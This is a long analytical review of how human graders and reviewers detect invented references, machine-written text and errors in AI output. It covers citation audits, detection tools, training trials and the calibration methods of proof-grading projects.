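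The same assumption is far less safe for text straight from a language model. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references on 40 topics in computer science, the models invented 14% to 95% of them. Earlier experiments cited by Zhao and colleagues, several of them on medical questions, found rates from 20% to 91%. Systems that search the web should do better than models that write references from memory, but the rate of invented references in published papers kept rising as such systems became common. A grader of AI systems therefore has much more reason to check references than a conference reviewer does, although both may have learned the same habits.

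### Planting false references

Audits can't distinguish reviewers who didn't check the references from those who checked and were fooled. An experiment could do this by planting false references in manuscripts whose other references have been verified. The planted ones should cover Ansari's categories, from obvious placeholders to working links that lead to the wrong paper. The manuscripts should also contain minor errors in references to real papers, such as a wrong year, to show whether reviewers wrongly flag real papers as invented.

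Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to three groups. One would receive the usual instructions, the second would also receive a warning like NeurIPS's, and the third would have to look up every reference and record where they found it. If the second group caught the placeholders but missed the subtler fakes, the warning would have led them to read the reference list but not to check it. If they missed the placeholders too, they probably never read the list. The third group would show how well reviewers detect fakes when they look up every reference, and how long that takes.

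Because the researchers would know which references were false, they could calculate d′ for each group and see whether the warning helped reviewers tell false references from real ones or only made them more suspicious. A similar experiment would be useful in medicine and law, where a false source may support a treatment or a court filing. The tests of AI-generated medical references measure how often models invent sources, not how often doctors notice.

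### Dividing the work between software and graders

Spot checks by graders would miss most cases. Of the 53 NeurIPS papers, 49 had only one or two invented references. If two references out of 50 are invented, a grader who looks up five at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one, and would have to look up 28 to have an 80% chance.

Software can check a paper's whole reference list cheaply, but deciding what to do with the citations it flags is difficult. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper, so checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would cost less than $900.

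Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand, then tested five tools on them. The last column shows d′, calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.86 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 1.60 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 1.44 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.69 |
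| HalRef | 24 | 53 | −0.06 |

RefChecker was best at separating good references from bad but still flagged half of the real ones. That can't have happened in the conference audit, where fewer than 1% of references failed, so the test probably counted minor warnings that the audit excluded. HalRef did no better than guessing, perhaps because it was designed for papers in one conference's layout. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document, so the tools' ranking could easily change with other papers.

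Even a highly accurate tool can raise more false alarms than correct flags when invented references are rare. GPTZero claims its tool is more than 99% accurate. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time about both real and invented references, and 50 references in 10,000 are invented. It will flag nearly all of those 50 but also about 100 real ones, so only about a third of its flags will be correct. GPTZero's staff checked every flag in the NeurIPS scan by hand, which is a better reason to trust the published cases than the accuracy figure.

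Other audits also had trouble separating invented references from false alarms. Xu and colleagues confirmed only 739 (29%) of their software's 2,530 flags. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audited references in AI survey papers and found that 78.5% of 939 supposedly phantom citations were text-extraction errors, while only 5.1% seemed to be invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in computing education papers, but most of the suspicious references it examined were ordinary irregularities or valid variants.

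General-purpose chatbots cannot replace a person in checking citations. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that models such as GPT-5.2 catch many fake citations but also flag nearly half of legitimate ones.

A person therefore has to confirm each flag, and this is most of the work. Sixteen people needed about a month to check the 2,530 flags in Xu and colleagues' audit. Ansari recommends running the software when authors submit a paper and letting them correct errors before review begins. Authors can usually resolve a false alarm quickly because they should have the source at hand, and the conference would need to examine only the remaining flags.

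Mistaken flags have become more serious as penalties have increased. ICLR treats one clear case of an invented citation as an ethics violation that can lead to rejection, and has hired GPTZero to check future submissions. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks and issued a statement on rejecting such papers. Badalova and Mayr also cite a *Nature* report that researchers who use invented references will face a ban from arXiv.

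It is less clear how much one bad reference should lower a grade. The NeurIPS board argues that a bad reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have asked a chatbot to format an incomplete reference to a real source. Ansari replies that readers still can't verify the claim, and that the reference may credit researchers with work they never did. Both arguments have merit, but in different cases. A reader can probably still find a real paper listed under the wrong authors and check the claim against it, but a claim that cites a nonexistent paper has lost its support. A rubric could list these as separate errors and have graders judge how much of the argument depends on the missing source.

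Databases may also become less reliable as invented references spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Their method accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so a widely copied fake reference could pass. A checker should therefore find the document itself, not just another citation of it.

Software of this kind can't determine whether a real source supports the claim attached to it. Zhao and colleagues consider such miscitations more common and harder to detect than invented references, and reliable methods for finding them are still in development. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study faced this problem when a wrong answer came with a source that looked relevant. A grading programme could give graders a linked reference list that software has already checked, so they can spend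 their time reading the sources that matter most to the argument. It could also plant a few real but irrelevant sources to test whether graders read them.

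## Trials of training people to spot machine text and its errors

Audits can show what reviewers missed, but finding out whether training would have helped them catch it requires a trial that trains some people and not others. Several trials have studied how people learn to recognise AI-written text, and practice with feedback helps. But someone can be very good at this without being able to find a faulty argument. The largest trial of training in error detection used papers written by people. Fewer trials have used errors in AI output, and most of them can't show whether trainees became better at telling flawed work from sound work or only more suspicious of everything.

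### A few minutes of training on GPT-3

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of a set of stories, local news articles and recipes. The texts were just over 100 words long. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. With its successor, GPT-3, they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

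The team then tried three kinds of training on the GPT-3 task, each with 390 new workers. Some read instructions that listed repetition and factual mistakes as useful signs, and grammar, spelling and style as misleading ones. Others practised on three texts and saw the right answer and a short explanation after each guess. The rest practised on three pairs, each with a human text and a machine text that began from the same prompt. Every worker then judged five texts.

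| Training | Accuracy | Machine texts called machine | Human texts called machine | d′ | Answers given as "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 36% | 0 | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.1 | 49% |
| Practice texts | 55% | 50% | 40% | 0.3 | 65% |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 51% | 45% | 0.2 | 53% |

The figures for human texts and d′ are calculated from the published ones, assuming workers saw equal numbers of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts raised overall accuracy significantly, and the gains were not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Workers who practised on pairs caught many more machine texts than untrained workers did, but they also mistook more human texts for machine ones, so much of the increase came from a greater readiness to label any text as machine-written.

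After the practice texts, the share of "definitely" answers from workers rose by 14 percentage points, while their accuracy rose by only five. Anyone who judged the training by the trainees' confidence would have considered it a success.

The practice texts did change what workers paid attention to. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons in 150 explanations from untrained workers and 150 from workers who had practised. The share that concerned content doubled, from 25% to 50%, and the share that concerned form, such as spelling or tone, fell from 47% to 33%. A programme would want this change in graders of AI work, but the workers' accuracy barely improved. It is evidently easier to get people to attend to content than to judge it well.

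### Feedback after every guess

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A randomly chosen group saw the right answer after every pair, while the others got their results only at the end.

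Readers who received feedback identified the human passage 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for readers who did not. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair for readers with feedback, but the other group did not improve.

Picking between two texts is easier than judging one alone, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-3. For a choice between two texts,

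d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

This gives a d′ of 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. Someone with a d′ of 0.55 who judged single passages without favouring either answer would be right about 61% of the time. That is still better than the 55% that Clark's best-trained group achieved, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

Feedback made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy, though it did not make them more confident on average. Without feedback, readers' more confident answers were less accurate, and their most confident answers were wrong more often than right. With feedback, their most confident answers were usually correct. This would matter in a grading programme that asks graders to refer doubtful cases to a supervisor, which fails if graders feel surest when they are wrong.

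In the lens model's terms, feedback also seems to have reduced the weight readers gave to a misleading cue, how easy a passage was to read. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times as high when the reader found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high. Readers apparently started out assuming that the more readable passage was the human one, and feedback partly corrected this.

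They did so without any explanation of what to look for, although Karelaia and Hogarth found that people gained nothing from learning only the right answers. Readers may have managed this because they saw the two labelled passages side by side and could work out the differences themselves. They also had the advantage of learning from facts about authorship. Graders may learn more slowly from the agreed scores of anchor responses, because those scores are opinions.

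### Frequent users and experienced teachers

By far the best results come from untrained people. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words and explain each verdict in a paragraph. The four who did not use AI for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones. The five who often wrote or edited with AI labelled 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones as AI-written. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

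Five people are too few to show what frequent users in general can do. The researchers also found the first one through a near-perfect score on a trial batch, then looked for others with similar backgrounds. People who edit AI text for a living may have been good at noticing style before they used a chatbot, so experience with chatbots may not fully explain their results.

Even these experts could lose their skill when the model changed. One of the five had caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but caught only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. This person had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. By majority vote, the panel still caught 97% of the o1-pro articles, so anyone running a programme who checked only the panel's verdicts would have missed this person's decline.

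Years of reading students' work did not have the same effect as using AI. In two experiments from the IPN, a German education research institute, neither the 89 novice teachers nor the 200 experienced ones could identify ChatGPT's texts among student essays, and both groups were overconfident (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *Do teachers spot AI?*). Some signs suggested that experienced teachers judged more accurately. Milička and colleagues say that this advantage appeared only with high-quality essays, and that the experienced teachers may not have realised a chatbot can write badly when asked to.

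American teachers did better with pairs of essays. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* reports that 69 high-school teachers picked out the student's essay about 70% of the time, and 140 students did so 62% of the time. The teachers did worse when the student's essay was particularly well written, and many said they had guessed that the better essay was ChatGPT's. A grader who treats good writing as a sign of AI will accuse students who write well of using it.

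### Why the results disagree

Converting the published rates to d′ puts most of these results on one scale, but the abstract of the IPN experiments gives no rates.

| Readers | Practice or feedback | What they judged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Clark) | None | Single texts of about 100 words, GPT-3 | 0 |
| Crowdworkers (Clark) | Three texts with answers | Same | 0.3 |
| Czech speakers (Milička) | None | Pairs of 100-word passages, GPT-4o | 0.2 |
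| Czech speakers (Milička) | 17 pairs with answers | Same | 0.5 |
| American teachers (UC San Diego) | None | Pairs of school essays, ChatGPT | 0.7 |
| People who don't write with AI (Russell) | None | Single articles of up to 1,000 words, GPT-4o | 0.1 |
| People who often write with AI (Russell) | Long use, no feedback | Same | 3.2 |

Practice with feedback has the strongest evidence of improving detection, because two of the studies compared separate groups with and without it. Longer texts contain more clues, but only readers who know the clues can use them. The people who didn't write with AI did little better than chance on full articles.

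How the researchers generated the texts probably matters too. Clark and colleagues gave GPT-3 three human texts to imitate, and Milička's team told GPT-4o to continue a human passage in the same style. Russell's team gave the models only a title, subtitle, length and publication name, so the texts may have shown more of the models' own style. No study varied text length, model and practice separately, so the table can't show how much each contributes.

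### Recognising AI text is not the same as finding its errors

Russell's experts most often pointed to words that chatbots overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and then to formulaic sentences and structure. A chatbot can use these words in both correct and wrong answers, so recognising them doesn't help a grader find mistakes.

In a test that mixes human and AI work, a grader who can only recognize AI text can appear able to find errors. Suppose that half the texts are by AI, and that 30% of the AI texts and 10% of the human ones are flawed. A grader who flags all the AI texts and no others, without checking any claims, will catch 75% of the flawed texts and flag 44% of the sound ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.83, which looks like a moderate ability to find errors. If the same grader then receives only AI texts, they will flag all of them, which does not separate the flawed texts from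 the sound ones. A trial of error detection therefore has to calculate d′ separately for AI work.

### Reviewers trained to find errors in human papers

Long before AI-written papers existed, the medical journal *BMJ* ran a large trial of training in error detection among its own peer reviewers. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes how the researchers randomly divided about 600 reviewers into three groups. One attended a full-day workshop on appraising clinical trials, another received a self-taught package based on the same material, and the third had no training. All the reviewers assessed an altered version of a published paper before the training, a second paper two to three months after it, and a third about six months later. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper.

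| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error in the second paper, but they still missed about two-thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. Schroter and colleagues conclude that short training has only a slight effect.

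The trained reviewers may not have forgotten what they had learned, since they found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more, perhaps because reviewing two flawed papers had given them practice. The papers may also have differed in difficulty. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials by an organisation that assesses medical evidence, is slightly more positive about error detection. It concludes with low certainty that training may slightly improve it, giving averages of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, which appear to come from the *BMJ* trial's third paper. It found little or no effect on the overall quality of reviews.

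The trial can't show whether training also made reviewers harsher on good papers, because every paper in it was badly flawed. Trained reviewers recommended rejection more often, which was the right verdict for these papers. Counting errors partly guards against rewarding mere suspicion, since a reviewer has to name a real fault to get credit. But a reviewer who lists more complaints will also find more of the planted errors by luck, and the trial did not measure unfounded complaints, such as the failed plagiarism accusations in Gupta and Pruthi's study.

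Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, because a few serious ones are enough to reject a paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed which errors reviewers in the same trial reported. They most often reported biased randomisation, a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

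This is a discouraging baseline for AI work, because the reviewers knew how human papers tend to go wrong and their training covered the type of study they were about to review. The workshop taught them what to check but did not use anchor responses, so it provides little evidence about calibration sessions.

### Teaching pupils and programmers about AI errors

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong, and pupils practised evaluating answers on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so its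 answers to those tended to be vague or incomplete.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| d′, counting rejection as a flag | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Pupils who attended the workshop rejected more of the incomplete prompts but did not reliably reject more of the good ones. General suspicion could explain part of this apparent gain in sensitivity, because the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of prompt. The pupils' verdicts on the chatbot's answers are better evidence of a gain. Those who had attended distinguished more sharply between answers to good prompts and answers to incomplete ones, and this difference was significant.

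The result is encouraging because the pupils applied a general habit of checking to problems they had not practised. But Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Noticing that an answer is too vague for the question is also easier than finding a confidently worded false statement in it.

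Programming teachers can plant errors in AI output automatically. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this in a first-year course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in plain language and a model wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the model inserted a realistic bug, and the system confirmed that the altered code still ran but failed a test. The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students. Students more often edited the code directly, and more often succeeded on their next attempt, when the fault came from an inserted bug than when it came from their own prompt.

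Many students wrote that the exercise had made them more careful, which may be true. But it trained them to repair code rather than to notice that it was wrong, because they already knew from a failed test that there was a bug. The system also altered nearly every correct program, so students saw hardly any sound AI code and had almost no chance to raise a false alarm. The study had no untrained group for comparison.

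The exercise would test error detection if the system hid the test results, left half of the programs intact, and had students approve or reject each one before running it. Including correct code would also make the exercise better training, since students who practise only on faulty code may come to expect a bug every time.

### Doctors who had already learned about AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half of them received ChatGPT advice with planted errors in three of their six cases, and they were free to ignore it. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors who received only sound advice. If they did as well as the other group on their three sound cases, they were right in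 only about 62% of the flawed ones.

Twenty hours of training clearly did not make these doctors immune to bad advice, though it may have helped.

The team's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), added a warning instead of more training. It again used six cases, three of them with errors. Some of the 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only ChatGPT's advice. But a doctor who distrusts an answer because the light is red hasn't necessarily found the error, and might do no better without the light.

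Studies of shorter courses often measure only what people think of their own abilities. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for American hospital doctors in training. The share who were confident that they could critically appraise AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate AI predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The doctors did not have to find any errors, so these results measure confidence and suspicion but not sensitivity. Clark's crowdworkers also became much more confident, but their skill improved very little.

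Distrusting AI may not protect people from its individual errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment that tried to "inoculate" people against AI misinformation by making them warier of AI as a source. Their general trust in AI fell, but specific false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before. A calibration session that only reminds graders that AI makes mistakes could have the same result.

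### Help at the moment of checking

Warnings can work better when they appear alongside the answer. Zhu et al. (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, measured how accurately people answered questions using an AI system that sometimes gave false information.

| Warning | No false information | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard | 97% | 81% | 69% |
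| Tailored to the answer | 100% | 89% | 81% |

People who saw warnings made far fewer mistakes when the system was wrong and almost none when it was right. This pattern suggests that they became better at telling good answers from bad, because general suspicion would also have lowered the figures in the first column. However, part of the improvement may have come from the tailored warnings directing people to the problem.

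Search results can help in a similar way. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who saw relevant web search results alongside an AI answer were better at detecting false statements. They also had a lower opinion of the AI system afterwards, but that isn't a problem for a programme that grades the system's work.

Neither aid depends on graders remembering a lesson from months before. If the aim is accurate scores, it may not matter whether the improvement comes from the grader or the tool. But a programme that compares training methods should give every group the same tools. Otherwise, evaluators could mistake improvements from the search results for effects of the training.

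### No direct comparison of human and AI anchors

No known trial randomly assigns graders to anchors from human work or from model output and then tests both groups on AI work. No known trial trains professional fact-checkers to find errors in AI text either. Such trials may exist, perhaps inside companies that hire experts to grade AI output. Clark's practice texts come closest, since people saw real machine text with explanations, but their task was to decide whether a person or a machine had written each text.

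A fair comparison of human-work and model-output anchors would need a third group, which studies human-work anchors and is also warned about AI. Model-output anchors would show graders what AI errors look like, but would also alert them that they are about to grade AI work. At Stockholm University, just knowing that AI texts might be present changed how teachers graded. If the group with model-output anchors did no better than the warned group, the warning would explain the benefit, and the programme would not need new anchors.

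All three groups should have the same rubric, the same number of anchors and equal time for discussion. They should then grade sound and flawed work by both people and AI systems. Their grades on the human work would show whether graders who learn to ignore polish become worse at judging work by people, as the lens model predicts.

The main practical obstacle is finding enough graders. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of s standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

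n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / s² ≈ 21 / s²

Schroter and colleagues wanted 190 reviewers in each group so that they could detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation in review quality. A project that could recruit only 20 mathematicians per group would have the same chance of detecting a difference only if it were about one standard deviation.

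## How proof-grading projects train graders on model outputs

No known trial compares human-work anchors with model-output anchors, but several groups have published how they prepared experts to grade AI-written mathematical proofs. In two of these projects, experts first graded a batch of AI proofs and discussed their disagreements, much as graders do in a calibration session. The projects report how often their graders agreed but don't compare them with graders who had practised on human proofs, so they are better evidence of how to train graders on AI work than of how much the training helps.

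### A scale made for contestants

Leading mathematics olympiads score each proof from 0 to 7. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) kept that scale for ProofBench, their collection of 435 graded AI proofs. The problems came from such contests, and a verdict of right or wrong would have hidden partial progress. Each problem has a marking scheme that divides the points among the steps of a solution. For one problem from the 2025 US olympiad, simplifying the problem earns one point and each of the three later steps earns two.

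Partial scores are easy to interpret when a contestant completes some steps and then stops, but AI systems seldom stop when they can't finish a proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,700 incorrect AI proofs and found that only 114 contained a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. The others were presented as complete, so graders had to find where the argument failed.

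The same number of points can also mean different things. The scheme for the US olympiad problem allows up to 5 points for a proof in which a key lemma, or intermediate result, is flawed. Dekoninck and colleagues' graders marked each proof only as correct or incorrect, and were told to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The faults they were told to tolerate were much smaller, such as an easily fixed calculation error, but a grader who took the threshold literally could pass a proof with a flawed key lemma. Even graders who know the scale from human contests therefore need examples of proofs that a project would pass and proofs that it would fail.

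### How the projects prepared their graders

Two other projects collected expert scores for harder mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers proofs at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, and *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) covers answers to research-level questions.

| Project | Graders | Problems | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
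| Open Proof Corpus | 13 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it | 1,010 | Correct or incorrect |
| ProofBench | 5 people with experience at the level of national olympiads or the Putnam, a university contest | 145 | 0 to 7 |
| IMProofBench | The mathematicians who wrote the questions | 77 | 0 to 3 |
| QEDBench | 48 people with PhD-level training | 272 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1 |

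The Open Proof Corpus began with a pilot in which four experienced graders graded about 300 AI proofs. About 35% of these proofs had two graders, compared with 10% in the project as a whole. The team encouraged graders to ask about every small ambiguity and revised the instructions afterwards. During the main grading, a coordinator reviewed disagreements and spoke to any grader who had many of them. Graders could also mark a verdict as uncertain or decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise.

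For ProofBench, two experts independently graded 108 AI proofs, discussed their differences until they agreed, and refined the rules before the rest of the team began. In the main grading, 41% of the proofs had more than one grader. If two scores differed by more than one point, the graders had to agree on whether the proof was incorrect (0), partly successful (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or fully correct (7). Scores of 6 and 7 would not trigger a discussion, even though only a 7 means that the proof is fully correct.

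In QEDBench's pilot, graders marked each proof correct or incorrect. The proofs often read coherently but failed on subtle special cases, so the team adopted a finer scale. In the main project, experts graded only problems in their own research fields. Most proofs were meant to have two independent graders, with a third to settle disagreements. The experts spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs, or roughly 44 minutes per proof including second readings.

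IMProofBench relies more on the grader's own expertise. Each question's author grades the answers, and the website hides the models' names until the author has graded them all. Authors also keep notes on their criteria to help them grade consistently. They usually know the solution well, but 23 of the 77 questions are open research problems, for which the author may have no solution to compare the answers with.

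### How much the agreement figures show

The published figures come from different scales, even though they look similar. The last column below shows how often two graders would agree if they picked scores at random, with every score equally likely.

| Project | What counts as agreement | Graders' agreement | Agreement from random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | Same verdict | 90.4% | 50% |
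| ProofBench | Scores within one point, from 0 to 7 | 87.5% | 34% |
| IMProofBench | Scores within one point, from 0 to 3 | 89.6% | 63% |
| IMProofBench | Same score, from 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 25% |

On a scale with only four scores, agreement within one point is much less impressive than on one with eight.

Dekoninck and colleagues used their figure to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is wrong about a share p of proofs, independently of the other, then

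agreement = (1 − p)² + p²

With agreement of 90.4%, p is about 5%. But graders may miss the same errors. Suppose that in 4% of proofs an error is so well hidden that both graders miss it. Agreement could still be 90.4%, while each grader would be wrong about 9% of the proofs. This is a realistic concern because most disagreements in the project arose when one grader had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. The agreement figure does not show how often both graders overlooked the same error.

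Graders find it even harder to agree on what is wrong with a proof. IMProofBench's graders mark whether each answer contains faulty logic, invented facts, calculation errors or conceptual errors. In a check on 43 questions, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 74.4% on invented facts and 66.7% on faulty logic. Two experts can therefore give a proof the same score for different reasons. They should also agree on the error before a programme uses that proof as an anchor.

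High agreement also doesn't show that practice on AI proofs helped, because people with olympiad experience might have agreed just as often without a pilot. Four of the Open Proof Corpus's 13 graders took part in its pilot, but comparing them with the other nine would not isolate the effect of practice, because the four were already experienced.

### Rules for gaps, citations and unfamiliar methods

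The Open Proof Corpus told its graders not to give AI systems the benefit of the doubt that capable students often get when a proof skips a step. The models had instructions to explain every step, so if a model called a step trivial and the reason wasn't immediately obvious, graders had to assume that the model couldn't derive it. Proofs also failed if they left out long algebraic calculations or generalised from a pattern without proving it. Graders could still forgive a missing step that required little reasoning.

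QEDBench is more lenient because its graders may accept an unstated step that a specialist would find trivial. Neither rule is better in general, but a project's organizers have to decide how much the intended reader knows before they can choose anchors.

Written rules may not replace a grader's own standards. Gonzalez and colleagues report that human graders often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid a central derivation, or assumed without justification that a graph was finite. They think the graders were enforcing the standards of a university course, although the rubric asked only for correctness by expert standards. The unjustified assumption is an error under either standard. For the advanced theorems, however, anchors with both acceptable and unacceptable citations would show graders when a citation can replace a derivation.

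The rules for citations should also depend on the level of the mathematics. The Open Proof Corpus rejects a proof that relies on a theorem graders can't quickly find online, which is sensible for school and undergraduate contests. In research mathematics, a real theorem may be hard to find. IMProofBench's second graders sometimes marked an answer as incorrect because they didn't know that a result it cited existed and applied. Graders who have learned that AI systems invent theorems could easily make this mistake more often.

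A valid proof may also use a different method from the reference solution. ProofBench's experts had to treat the marking scheme as a guide rather than a checklist and give credit for other valid methods. This was especially necessary because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the schemes. Experts who reviewed a sample of the schemes rated most of them highly, but complained that many gave points just for stating a lemma and that partial credit was usually based on the official solution. QEDBench's graders also had to give full credit to any logically complete proof. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they may have missed some valid but unconventional proofs.

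AI systems sometimes leave abandoned attempts in their answers. In one ProofBench example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote incorrect equations, started again and produced a valid proof. The human experts judged the final argument, but an AI grader that Ma and colleagues built tended to penalise such early mistakes even when the final proof was correct.

### Why QEDBench's scale is uneven

QEDBench's scale has two levels close to the top because many AI proofs are nearly right.

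| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a missing explanation or minor special case |
| 0.75 | One small error that does not affect the rest of the proof |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or a medium-sized one that affects other parts |
| 0.25 | Severe failings, such as a large early error that invalidates what follows |
| 0 | Completely wrong, or not a proof of the required statement |

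Gonzalez and colleagues count a score of 0.9 or higher as a pass. A proof that leaves a true statement unexplained can earn 0.9 and pass, but one with a false statement can earn at most 0.75, so it fails.

An average score can hide how many proofs pass. A model that scores 0.75 on all ten of its proofs has no passes. Another that scores 0.9 on eight proofs and 0 on two has a slightly lower average, 0.72, but passes 80% of the time. Anyone who wants proofs they can rely on should look at the pass rate as well as the average. Graders also need several anchors at the boundary between 0.75 and 0.9, because an error of only 0.15 there changes whether a proof passes.

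### Errors that the anchors should include

The projects describe several kinds of error that would make useful anchors.

| Error | Example | What a grader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed inequality | DeepSeek-R1 subtracted a quantity that was at least 3, but continued as if it were at most 3 | The direction of each inequality, especially after a subtraction |
| General claim from a few cases | xAI's Grok 3 Mini tested particular triangles, blamed mismatches on rounding and claimed a result for all triangles | Whether any argument covers the general case |
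| Irrelevant citation | Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in over 15 solutions, often to problems outside geometry | Whether the source supports the step |
| Impressive but unverified method | Gemini built an elaborate argument about paths without checking that they did not cross | The conditions the method requires |
| False "well-known result" | Several research-level answers hid a wrong assumption behind this kind of phrase | Whether the claim has a counterexample |

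Students make some of these errors too, such as reversing inequalities and generalising from examples. All the graded proofs in these collections are by AI, so the collections can't show how much more often AI systems make these errors. Schmitt and colleagues do report one difference between AI solutions and the human work that research mathematicians usually read. Their graders found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of the AI solutions, and some models had misconceptions that a professional in the field would be unlikely to have.

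Graders used to mathematicians' papers may skim the elementary steps, which in an AI proof can need as much checking as the difficult ones. This is a good reason to use model outputs as anchors.

Schmitt and colleagues also noticed that different models sometimes took the same invalid shortcut. A grader who sees several similar arguments might take the similarity as evidence that they are correct. An anchor set could include two such proofs from different models to show graders that models can agree on an invalid argument.

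### When graders see an AI system's opinion

AI systems also helped with the grading. After several hundred proofs, the Open Proof Corpus began showing graders a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed up to four possible problems with the proof but gave no verdict. Graders reported that these summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. ProofBench's experts could see an optional AI judgment. QEDBench used GPT-5.2 Pro to draft the rubrics and Gemini 3.0 Pro to check them, and human experts then revised them.

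A summary can point out an error that a grader would have missed, but it may also distract the grader from errors it doesn't mention. Two graders who see the same incomplete summary are more likely to miss the same error, so they could agree more often while grading less accurately.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked for bias by comparing how often graders agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the team added the summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias. That conclusion is too strong, because the team changed the mix of problems throughout the project, adding harder ones when models did well, so the proofs before and after may not be comparable. Finding no significant difference also doesn't rule out a modest effect. In the experiments where o4-mini chose which proofs graders would see, the team sensibly left the summaries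 out.

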